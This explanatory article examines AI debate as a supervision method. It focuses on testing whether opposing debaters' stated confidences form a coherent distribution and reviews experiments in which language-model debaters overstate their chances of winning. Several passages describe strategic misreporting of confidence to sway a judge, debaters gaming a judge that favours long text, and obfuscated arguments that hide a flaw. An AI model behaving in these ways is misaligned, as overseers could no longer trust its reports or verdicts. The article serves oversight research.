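# Checking whether opposing AI debaters' stated confidences add up to a coherent distribution

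## AI debate, stated confidence and what it means for probabilities to add up

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisor. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which training then rewards. Each debater can also state a confidence, a number for how likely its answer is to be correct or how likely it is to win. Opposing answers cannot both be correct, so anyone can check whether the two numbers add up to more than 100% without knowing the right answer. Interpreting a total that is too high is harder, because a debater can arrive at a high number in several different ways.

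*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method as a game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point that ends up deciding the argument, rather than compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali. The method depends on the empirical claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

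*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other looks for bugs in it. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one library call, then to which version of the library the production system runs. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

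Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train debaters with opposed rewards in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether her answer is correct. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes that her answer is correct, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes are for Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

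How much debate helps a weak judge depends on which models debate and judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. One debater proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge ruled on whether it was correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends its answer and nobody replies. Debate raised the judge's score, an average of how well it handles correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Among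 the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% under consultancy and only 16–31% under debate.

### Why ask a debater for a number

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. This keeps debates short but is unfair to an argument that combines several pieces of weak evidence. To remedy this, they have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. Stated confidence can also help debaters who are trying to reach a shared answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a way of training models first to state accurate confidences and then to use each other's.

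A debater's stated confidence is useful only if it tracks something, which people usually check by comparing it with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. But people turn to debate mostly where they have no ground truth. Kenton and colleagues imitated that situation by keeping the correct answers to their mathematics problems out of debate training, since "if such labels existed, one would simply use them directly". They have in mind tasks such as summarising very long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing subjective values. A test that needs no answer key would appeal to anyone overseeing such tasks.

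Suppose one debater says its answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and its opponent, defending the opposite answer, says 70%. The two confidences total 150%, so the excess, the amount above 100%, is 50 percentage points. A judge can calculate this without understanding the argument.

The debaters' confidences must total at most 100% only if their answers are mutually exclusive. In the original game, the debaters may give the same answer, in which case confidences of 80% and 70% do not conflict. If both answers could be wrong, as Alaska and Bali could both be poor choices, a total below 100% is fine because the remaining probability belongs to other possibilities.

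### Expecting to win and expecting to be right

A debater asked "How confident are you?" could answer with either of two probabilities. A truth probability is the debater's stated chance that its side's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. A win probability is its stated chance that the judge will decide for its side. The two would be equal if the judge were perfect, but real judges are far from perfect.

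In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of one strong model argued for a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so about 42% of their final judgments still went to the false statement. A debater that correctly identified its assigned statement as false could therefore accurately report a near-zero probability that the statement was true and a 42% probability of winning.

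The gap can be much wider than that. In preliminary runs without word limits on the critic, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew very long and he won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured long text. A well-informed Bob should have expected to win nearly every time, even against correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a subtler way to win, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere.

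The stated confidences can add up to more than 100% just because the debaters report different quantities. In the example above, the debater with the false statement might give its probability of winning, 42%, while its opponent, certain of the facts, gives the probability that its own statement is true, 100%. The total is then 142%, though neither debater has misjudged or misreported anything. It would be 100% if both gave win probabilities (42% and 58%) or both gave truth probabilities (0% and 100%).

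Two debaters' win probabilities must total 100% only if the rules require exactly one winner. In the protocol that Elasky and colleagues used, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both debaters can win or both can lose. If the critic agrees, both debaters can be 80% confident of winning without contradiction.

### Coherence, calibration and payment for accuracy

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance is incoherent, because the two add up to 110%.

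In *La prévision* (1937), the statistician Bruno de Finetti explained the idea through betting, a connection the philosopher Frank Ramsey had made earlier in passing. De Finetti treated a person's probability for a claim as the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet paying $1 if the claim is true. He showed that if someone's prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can choose a set of bets at those prices, called a Dutch book, that makes the person lose money whatever happens. Roughly, the converse also holds, so no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

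In the simplest example, from a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, one person assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. That person would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1.

Philosophers still dispute how much the possibility of a sure betting loss proves about rationality. Nobody loses money just by holding incoherent opinions, and anyone can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give the incoherent person a sure gain. Checking stated confidences requires only the weaker claim that incoherent numbers conflict, so at least one must change before they can all come from one distribution.

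Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Unlike coherence, calibration can only be measured with known outcomes, usually many of them. Language models are often poorly calibrated. In one experiment in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), debating models were right 62.9% of the time when they stated a confidence between 60% and 70%, but only about 58% of the time when they stated 90% or more.

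Probabilities can be coherent and still badly wrong. Someone who gives 99% to a false claim and 1% to its true negation is coherent, while someone who gives them 60% and 50% is incoherent but much nearer the truth. The Brier score measures the error as the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. The coherent speaker scores 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the incoherent one scores about 0.31. Two debaters can likewise pass the adding-up check with 99% confidence on the wrong side and 1% on the right one.

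The Brier score also works as a payment rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. To see that the Brier score qualifies, let p be a debater's real estimate and r the number it reports. Its expected penalty is

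p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The debater controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p. If the debater's real estimate is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

A rule can look just as reasonable and still reward exaggeration. Suppose an overseer pays the debater r dollars if it turns out right and 1 − r if it turns out wrong. The debater then earns more for being confident when right and cautious when wrong. But if its real estimate is 70%, it expects 58 cents for saying 70% and 70 cents for saying 100%.

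Any such scoring rule needs an outcome to score against. An overseer can score a win probability against the judge's verdict, and so can reward accurate win probabilities even on questions nobody can grade. Scoring a truth probability requires knowing the correct answer. The training reward in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, which uses a logarithm instead of a square, also depends on knowing which answers were correct.

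### From one speaker to two

De Finetti's result concerns one speaker's probabilities. A debater who says 80% for its own side presumably gives 20% to the other, and an opponent who says 70% presumably gives 30%, so each is coherent alone. Suppose a bookmaker sells each debater a bet that pays $1 if its own side is right, charging the first 80 cents and the second 70. The bookmaker takes in $1.50 and pays out $1, so the debaters are certain to lose 50 cents between them. But neither has accepted a sure loss, because the first gains 20 cents if it is right and the second gains 30.

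To object to the pair of stated confidences, an overseer needs a further argument that the two debaters ought to agree, based on what they know and what they assumed beforehand. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) rely on such an argument in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Their debaters state win probabilities in a contest with one winner, and both can read the transcript, so Prasad and Nguyen treat high confidence on both sides as a sign of overconfidence. This inference depends largely on the shared transcript, and de Finetti's theorem alone could not support it.

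When two opposing confidences do exceed 100%, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can hold at once.

The debaters may have different evidence. One may have read a document that the other has not, and each stated confidence may be reasonable given the evidence its debater had. This can happen even between copies of the same model. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, each debater reasons in text that the other cannot see, so one may have found an error in a calculation that the other never examined.

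Another possible explanation for the excess is that at least one debater is overconfident, and its number is a sincere but poor estimate. Models can be overconfident even when they aren't competing. In one case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model, Ministral, compared their answers to hard arithmetic problems. Their average stated confidence was 98.1%, but their accuracy was 14.4%. Across the models in that paper, between 78.5% and 95.6% of stated confidences were exactly 100. If two debaters both answer 100 almost regardless of the question, their confidences will add up to 200, an excess of 100 points, nearly every time they disagree.

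The overseer may also be at fault. The question may have led one debater to report its chance of winning and the other its chance of being right, or the rules may allow both to win. The payment rule may reward exaggeration, as the one with r and 1 − r does. Fixing the question or the payment rule would then remove the excess without changing what the debaters know.

The most worrying explanation for an overseer is strategic misreporting, in which a debater states a confidence that differs from its own estimate because doing so earns more reward. A debater whose own estimate is 40% might announce 80% because confident speakers sway the judge. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the debater isn't penalized for the false number. An overconfident debater would also announce 80%, so the excess over 100% would be the same. Prasad and Nguyen tried to rule out strategic misreporting by keeping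 the confidence reports private in most of their debates, so that a debater couldn't use them to bluff its opponent.

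## When two honest debaters may exceed 100%: a worked example

Two debaters can be honest, reason correctly and still state confidences that total 160%, if each has seen evidence that the other has not.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each with a 50% chance of being right. Alice argues for one and Bob for the other. Before the debate, each privately sees a clue that points to one of the answers. Each clue points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the two clues go wrong independently. The judge always picks the right answer, so the probability that a debater's answer is right equals the probability that the debater wins.

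Alice should state 80% if her clue favours her own side and 20% if it favours Bob's. She would see a clue favouring her side 80% of the time if her answer is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong, so Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

| Clues | How often | Alice states | Bob states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
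| Each favours its holder | 16% | 80% | 80% | 160% |
| Both favour Alice | 34% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Both favour Bob | 34% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Each favours the opponent | 16% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The total is 160% when the debater with the right answer has a correct clue (probability 0.8) and the opponent has a wrong one (probability 0.2), which happens in 16% of debates (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). The 40% total is equally common, so the average over many debates is 100%.

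### Sharing the evidence

If Alice and Bob show each other their clues, the total becomes 100% in every debate. Conflicting clues cancel out and both debaters go back to 50%. If both clues favour Alice, her confidence rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), about 94%, and Bob's falls to 6%.

They could get the same result by announcing only their confidences, because a debater states 80% only after getting a favourable clue. Aumann (1976) proved a general theorem about such exchanges in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. If their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Two opposing debaters' confidences would then add up to exactly 100%.

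Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, since 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They would have to keep revising and announcing their estimates until they matched.

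Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's number. Each must also know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Another of Aumann's examples, recast as a debate, has four equally likely cases, and Alice's answer is right in cases 1 and 4. Alice learns only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Alice is 1/2 confident in her answer and Bob is 2/3 confident in his, for a total of about 117%. Each can work out the other's number, but Bob can't rule out case 3, in which Alice would be unsure of his. If Bob announces his 2/3, Alice can rule out case 4. Her confidence would then drop to zero in case 3, but in case 1 it stays at 1/2. When Bob hears that it hasn't changed, he can rule out case 3, and his confidence drops to 1/2 as well.

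The common prior matters just as much. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), explain that it means two people would believe the same thing given the same information. Another person's opinion is then a summary of everything that person knows. Without a common prior, the debaters' confidences can add up to more than 100% even after they share all their information. Suppose Alice and Bob each start out 60% confident in their own side. If they share clues that conflict, both stay at 60%, and the total is 120%. If both clues favour Alice, she ends at 96% and Bob at about 9%, for a total of about 105%.

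It is debatable whether rational people could have such different priors. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann also notes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. Announcing the numbers makes them common knowledge only if the two people trust each other, which is hard to expect of debaters rewarded for beating each other.

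### The average total over many debates

An overseer usually knows neither the debaters' clues nor their priors, but can still test a long record of their stated confidences. If Alice is calibrated, she wins 80% of the debates in which she states 80%, 20% of those in which she states 20%, and so on. Her average confidence must therefore equal her win rate. The same is true of Bob if he is calibrated. Since every debate has exactly one winner, their win rates add up to 100%, and so must their average confidences. This holds even if one debater is stronger. If Alice wins 70% of the debates, her average confidence should be 70% and Bob's should be 30%.

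This test needs a fair number of debates. In the two-clue example, the total has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points, so the average over 100 independent debates has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A single debate has a total of 160% about one time in six, but an average of 120% over 100 debates would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, applied the same reasoning to people. They asked 74 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates for their chances of scoring in the top half on a quiz, under a payment rule that rewarded accurate answers. The average should have been 50%, or just under 52% given that students could choose only even numbers. It was 67.2%. Two opponents with that average confidence would total about 134%. The researchers caution that some students may have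 overstated their chances to look good, since exaggerating by 30 points cost less than 54 cents on average.

### Why counting confident debaters is not enough

Counting how often both debaters expect to win is a simpler test, but a high count alone is not evidence of overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed a similar result in *Apparent Overconfidence*. Most people in a group can rate themselves better than average even if they all update correctly on what they know, so such ratings alone are not evidence of overconfidence, as psychologists had long believed they were.

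Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), explains this with a population of drivers. A third are low-skilled and have an accident in a given period with probability 4/5, a third are medium-skilled with probability 2/5, and a third are highly skilled and never have one. Nobody knows their own skill at first. After one period, the 60% of drivers who had no accident each have a 5/9 chance of being highly skilled, so they rightly consider themselves better than average. The other 40% had an accident, so they know they are not highly skilled. The average stated chance of being in the top third is 0.6 × 5/9 + 0.4 × 0, which is exactly one third.

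The same can happen with two competitors. In another of Benoît and Dubra's examples, two firms take a test that the more skilled firm passes 99% of the time and the less skilled one 98% of the time. A firm that passes has a 50.25% chance of being the more skilled one, and both pass in about 97% of cases. In 97% of their debates, two calibrated debaters could likewise each think they were more likely to win than lose, but their confidences would add up to only 100.5%. The average total is more informative than the number of debates in which the total exceeds 100%, because it reflects how confident the debaters are.

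### How often both sides can be very confident

A second test limits how often both debaters can state a high confidence. In 300 debates, there are 300 wins. Calibrated debaters win at least three quarters of the debates in which they state 75% or more, so they can make at most 400 such statements, of which at most 100 can come from losers. Whenever both debaters state at least 75%, one of them loses, so this can happen in at most 100 of the 300 debates.

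In general, if both debaters are calibrated, both can state at least t in no more than

(1 − t)/t

of their debates, for any t above 50%. The limit is one third at 75%, one quarter at 80% and one ninth at 90%. It also follows from an inequality that Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, proved for two people who start with the same opinion and then receive different information.

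Debaters reach this limit if the one with the right answer always finds a favourable clue and the other finds one a third of the time. A debater with a favourable clue is then right with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. Both state 75% in a third of debates. In the rest, the debater without a favourable clue must be wrong, so it states zero. Benoît and Dubra worked out the equivalent case for two firms, where both can be two-thirds sure of being the better one in at most half of cases.

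In the two-clue example, both debaters state 80% in 16% of debates, below the limit of 25%. Suppose another pair both state 80% in half their debates and both state 20% in the other half. Their confidences add up to 100% on average, so they pass the first test, but they fail the second because they both state 80% twice as often as the limit allows.

The reverse also happens. Benoît and colleagues tested the students' answers against a related limit on how many individuals can reasonably claim a given level of confidence. Up to 62% of the students could reasonably claim at least an 80% chance of reaching the top half, but only 35% did. The students' answers passed this test at every level of confidence and clearly failed the average test.

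### The full condition

*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) considers two experts who start with the same information and the same prior and then learn different things. It gives the exact condition for which joint patterns of opinion about one event can arise this way. To apply this condition to a debate, an overseer converts Bob's confidence in his own side into a probability for Alice's, so that his 80% becomes 20%.

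The condition is easiest to understand through betting. A bookmaker chooses a list of confidence levels for each debater. Whenever a debater states a level on their list, the bookmaker sells them a bet that pays $1 if their side wins, at a price equal to the stated confidence. Calibrated debaters break even on average, so the bookmaker must too. But only one side can win, so the bookmaker never pays more than $1 per debate, and pays nothing in debates without a sale. This gives

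average takings per debate ≤ share of debates with at least one sale.

If the takings were higher, the bookmaker would profit whichever sides won. De Finetti's bookmaker could profit this way from one incoherent person, but this one needs two people and a long run of debates.

Calibrated debaters must satisfy this inequality for every choice of lists, and their average total must be 100%. Dawid and colleagues showed that these requirements are also sufficient. If a pattern of confidences meets them all, some arrangement of private clues would make both debaters calibrated. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) showed that the condition is a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem, limiting how far two people can disagree when their opinions are only approximately common knowledge.

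The result covers questions with two possible answers and a common prior. An overseer can apply it to a track record without knowing the debaters' priors, because calibration against actual frequencies has the same mathematical form, as Dawid and colleagues point out. The overseer must try lists with every combination of confidence levels, since Arieli and colleagues constructed an impossible pattern that passes whenever each list is a single unbroken range. If debaters use only a few different numbers, there are few combinations to check. With a limited number of debates, an overseer would also have to allow for chance.

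The full condition can expose errors that the two simpler tests miss. Suppose Alice and Bob believe their clues are right 80% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time. Each still states 80% in half the debates and 20% in the other half, so the average total is 100%. Both state 80% in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of debates, just inside the 25% limit. But suppose a bookmaker sells each debater a bet that pays $1 if they win, and does so only when they state 80%, for 80 cents. He collects an average of 80 cents per debate but makes a sale in only 76% of debates. Since only one debater can win, he pays out at most 76 cents per debate on average, so Alice and Bob can't both be calibrated. They might never suspect this, because a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, as Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*.

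Even the full condition can miss smaller errors. If calibrated debaters state only 80% or 20%, each half the time, Arieli and colleagues' results imply that both can state 80% in at most 20% of debates. They reach that figure if their clues are never both wrong. If Alice and Bob's clues were right 75% of the time instead of 80%, both would state 80% in slightly under 19% of debates. They would be overconfident, but calibrated debaters with different clues could produce the same numbers.

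Arieli and colleagues also found that calibrated people can disagree more often than one might expect. In one case, each person's probability is either 1/3 or 2/3. In a debate, someone who is two-thirds confident of winning should then think it two-thirds likely that the opponent is equally confident of winning.

### Debates held only when the debaters disagree

So far, Alice and Bob have had fixed sides and have debated every question. Suppose instead that each backs the answer their own clue favours, and they debate only when they back different answers, which happens on 32% of questions. If each states the 80% confidence that their clue supports, the two figures add up to 160% in every debate, even though each debater wins only half the time.

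Both debaters are still calibrated over all the questions, with each right 80% of the time. They are right about 94% of the time on the 68% of questions where they agree, and each is right half the time on the 32% where they disagree, which are the only questions the overseer sees.

To be calibrated in the debates themselves, Alice has to take into account that a debate happens only when Bob's clue conflicts with hers. She and Bob should therefore both state 50%. If sides were fixed, holding debates only when the clues conflict would not raise the average total, because totals of 160% and 40% would be equally common. Letting the debaters choose their sides removes the 40% cases. An overseer who sets up debates wherever two models give different answers therefore needs to tell the models how the debates were selected before asking for their confidence, and to ask about their chances in this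 debate rather than on questions of this type.

People may find this adjustment difficult. Benoît and colleagues describe a market-entry experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo in which too many participants chose to compete, and the excess was much larger among people who had volunteered knowing that their pay would depend on skill. This may be because the volunteers didn't consider that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

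### Which debater is at fault

Even when an average total is clearly too high, it gives only the debaters' combined error:

average excess = (Alice's average confidence − her win rate) + (Bob's average confidence − his win rate).

Suppose Alice's average confidence is 80% and Bob's is 60%, an excess of 40 points. If Alice wins 80% of the debates, she is right on average and Bob overstates his chances by 40 points, even though he states the lower number. If she wins 40%, Bob is right on average and Alice overstates her chances by 40 points. An overseer can find out who is overconfident by counting the judge's verdicts, but only if the stated confidences are probabilities of winning.

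Benoît and colleagues could tell which groups of students were overconfident because they had the quiz scores. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves, on average, a 71% chance of reaching the top half, and 71% of them did. Those with four correct answers gave themselves 69%, but only 41% succeeded, and those with three gave themselves 68%, but only 36% did. Nearly all the overconfidence came from these last two groups, though their stated chances were almost the same as the first group's.

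## Ten language models debating policy: both sides expected to win

Prasad and Nguyen tried the adding-up check on ten language models, which debated six policy motions. Policy motions have no answer key against which to score a truth probability, so they asked for win probabilities instead. Each debate had three rounds: an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After giving each speech, and before seeing the opponent's speech from that round, a debater placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory.

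The experiment had four conditions, with 60 debates in each. In one, two different models debated. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself. The copies bet privately with no further information in one of these three, learned beforehand that their chance of winning was exactly 50% in another, and placed bets that the opponent could see in the last.

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Opening total | Closing total |
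|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 146% | 167% |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 128% | 150% |
| Copies told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 100% | 114% |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5% | 74.1% | 127% | 148% |

Calibrated debaters would average 100% in both the last two columns. Only the copies that knew their odds did, and only in the opening round.

### Applying the two tests

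The cross-model closing total is 67 points too high, far more than chance could explain. If totals varied as much as in the two-clue example, the average over 60 debates would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. Totals from calibrated debaters can't have a standard deviation above 100 points, and even that extreme would give a standard error of only 13, leaving the excess at more than five standard errors. These figures treat the debates as independent, which probably makes the standard errors too small, since ten debates on the same motion are likely to resemble each other.

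The second test checks how often both debaters are very confident. Both bet more than 75 at the end of 37 of the 60 cross-model debates (61.7%). If the debaters were calibrated, this could happen in at most one third of the debates, or 20 of 60.

Prasad and Nguyen call it "mathematically impossible" for both sides to have such a high chance of winning. The actual chances can't both be that high if they come from one distribution, but two honest estimates in a single debate can be, because the debaters had slightly different information. At the closing bet, each had access to its own closing speech but not its opponent's, and neither ever had access to the other's private reasoning.

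This difference in information can't account for much of the excess, though. Suppose the earlier speeches left both debaters at 50%. A bet of 75% would be justified only if the debater's closing speech were three times as likely to come from an eventual winner as from an eventual loser, and the average closing bet of 83% only if it were five times as likely. Some debaters would also write weak closing speeches and drop below 50%, and those low bets would bring the average total back to 100%. But in the 60 cross-model debates, every debater, including every loser, closed above 50%.

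The two sides' total confidence also moved further from 100% during the debate, rising from 146% at the opening bets to 167% at the closing bets. The debaters had no speeches in common when they placed their opening bets, but by the closing bets both had read two openings and two rebuttals. Two debaters with a common prior should usually agree more closely as their shared evidence grows.

Prasad and Nguyen write that both debaters finished more than 50% confident of winning in 61.7% of all debates, but the rows of their table give about 87.5%, or 210 of the 240 debates, and 100% for the cross-model debates. The 61.7% is the share of cross-model debates in which both finished above 75%. The 75% threshold is the one that matters for judging overconfidence. The corrected count at 50% makes the models look worse, but it is weak evidence, because calibrated competitors can both be just over 50%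 sure in nearly every contest.

### What debates between copies add

Two different models might produce the excess because each starts out believing it is the better debater. That explanation is harder to apply to copies of one model. When models debated copies of themselves, the average opening bet fell by about nine points, but the excess was still 28 points at the opening and 50 at the close.

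When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses, so the model's win rate is 50% however good or bad the judge is. An overseer can therefore measure the model's average overconfidence by subtracting 50 from its average bet. For the ten models together, this comes to 14 points at the opening and 25 at the close.

The copies were told their odds, so they should have started at 50%. Their opening bets averaged 50.0%, so they evidently used the information. By the end, the average had risen to 57.1%. A debater can reasonably raise its bet above 50% if its opponent argues badly, but the opponent should then lower its bet by a similar amount, keeping the average near 50%.

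A rise in average confidence is suspicious even without comparing opponents. A debater who expects to be 75% confident by the end of a debate has good reason to be 75% confident already. New evidence can raise or lower a calibrated debater's estimate in any one debate, but over many debates the changes should average out to about zero. Instead, the average bet rose in all four conditions, by 7 points among the copies that knew their odds and by 10 or 11 points in the other three.

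The models seem to make two errors. They start out too confident, an error that depends on the opponent and disappears when someone supplies the odds. They also tend to treat the debate itself as evidence in their favor. Supplying the odds reduced the closing excess from 50 points to 14. Of that 36-point improvement, 28 points came from lower starting confidence and 8 from a slower rise.

### A bet is not quite a probability

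Prasad and Nguyen interpret the bets as win probabilities. Whether that is fair depends on what a debater expected to gain or lose by betting.

Suppose a debater takes the word "bet" literally. It stakes b points, gains b if it wins and loses b if it loses. If its real chance of winning is p, its expected gain is

b(2p − 1).

A debater with a 60% chance of winning gains 12 points on average by betting 60 and 20 by betting 100. The best bet is 100 whenever p is above 50% and 0 whenever it is below. If instead a winner gains b and a loser forfeits nothing, the expected gain is pb, and 100 is the best bet for anyone with any chance of winning. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would make the honest probability the best bet, but neither reading does.

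This could undermine the average test as well as the individual bets. Benoît and Dubra's two firms, for example, are calibrated, and usually each is just over 50% sure that it is the better one. Under the win-b-or-lose-b rule, both would then bet 100. An overseer who read the bets as probabilities would see totals of 200% and wrongly conclude that both firms were far too confident.

The models don't seem to have bet like this. Their closing bets averaged 83 in the cross-model debates, where a gambler who expected to win would have staked 100. The copies that were told their odds were even give stronger evidence, because their bets averaged 50.0. At even odds, every stake has an expected gain of zero under the win-b-or-lose-b rule, so a gambler would have no reason to prefer 50, but a model reporting its probability of winning would. Most of the bets are probably reports of confidence expressed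 as stakes. A repeat of the experiment could easily settle the matter by asking for a probability and scoring it against the verdict.

### Were the models bluffing?

The models bet about the same whether or not their opponent could see the bets. The opening total was 127% with public bets and 128% with private ones, and the closing totals were 148% and 150%. If the models had inflated their bets to intimidate an opponent, the public bets should have been higher.

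This counts against bluffing as the main source of the excess, but the models had little to gain from bluffing in this experiment. Their sides were assigned, so showing confidence could not make an opponent concede. Prasad and Nguyen also had not trained the models on the outcomes of these debates. A model trained over thousands of debates in which stating high confidence helped it win might learn to bluff, and might carry the habit over into its private reports.

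The models' private reasoning is harder to interpret, because what debaters wrote in their scratchpads sometimes disagreed with their bets. For example, a debater might describe a debate as evenly matched and then bet 80. It may be misreporting its confidence, or its written reasoning may only loosely influence the number it produces, a concern Prasad and Nguyen raise. The mismatch alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A mismatch that grew when a higher bet earned a larger reward, and shrank when it didn't, would be better evidence of strategic misreporting.

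### The jury and the remedies

A jury of language models picked the winners, but it was unreliable, so its verdicts are a poor guide to which of two different models had misjudged its chances. This doesn't affect the test of average confidence, which relies only on the rule that one side wins.

An unreliable jury also makes high bets less reasonable. If a jury chooses the stronger case only 70% of the time, a debater certain that it has the stronger case should bet 70, and one with any doubts should bet less. Many of the closing bets would then have been too high even for a debater that had judged the arguments correctly, unless it also knew which way the jury tended to err.

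Besides telling debaters the odds, Prasad and Nguyen tried asking them to consider how they might lose. The debaters' confidence then rose less during the debate. This suggests that part of the rise comes from models focusing mainly on their own case, which they can partly correct when prompted.

Lower bets are not necessarily better. Subtracting 25 points from every closing bet by the privately betting copies would bring their average total to almost exactly 100%, but the bets would be no better at distinguishing debates the model was going to win from those it was going to lose. An overseer who judged a remedy only by the total could reward a model that had merely learned to lower every bet by the same amount.

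### When debaters can change their answers

The models Prasad and Nguyen tested all date from 2025 or earlier. More recent experiments use cooperative debate, in which models try to reach the right answer together and may change their minds. A general rise in confidence can be justified in that setting because all the debaters can become more accurate, whereas in a contest with one winner, both sides' chances can't improve at once.

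*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) paired two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One question was whether talent affects how hard students work at elite institutions, given that talent and hard work both help people get in and are negatively correlated among those admitted. DeepSeek-R1 inferred from the correlation that it does. Qwen3 objected that selection alone would produce the correlation, since less talented students must have worked hard to be admitted, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer.

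One model, chosen at random, gave an answer and a confidence. The other checked the reasoning and either agreed, which ended the debate, or objected. The first could then defend or revise its answer, and if it defended it, the second got a final reply. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. The two models failed to agree on only 148 questions.

Neither model ever stated a confidence below 60%, so their confidences would total at least 120% whenever they gave opposite answers. That total is less damning here than it would be in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, where sides are assigned and a debater with a weak case can state 20%. A model that is free to choose between yes and no picks the answer it finds more likely, so it should state at least 50%, and the confidences of two such models should total at least 100% when they disagree.

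The answer key provides better evidence of overconfidence. Both models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In 577 cases the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the exchange later corrected. The models also rarely stated a confidence between 65% and 80%. Vamosi suggests that they may have something like an internal high-or-low signal, which they turn into an arbitrary percentage. If so, the sum of two such percentages looks more precise than it is.

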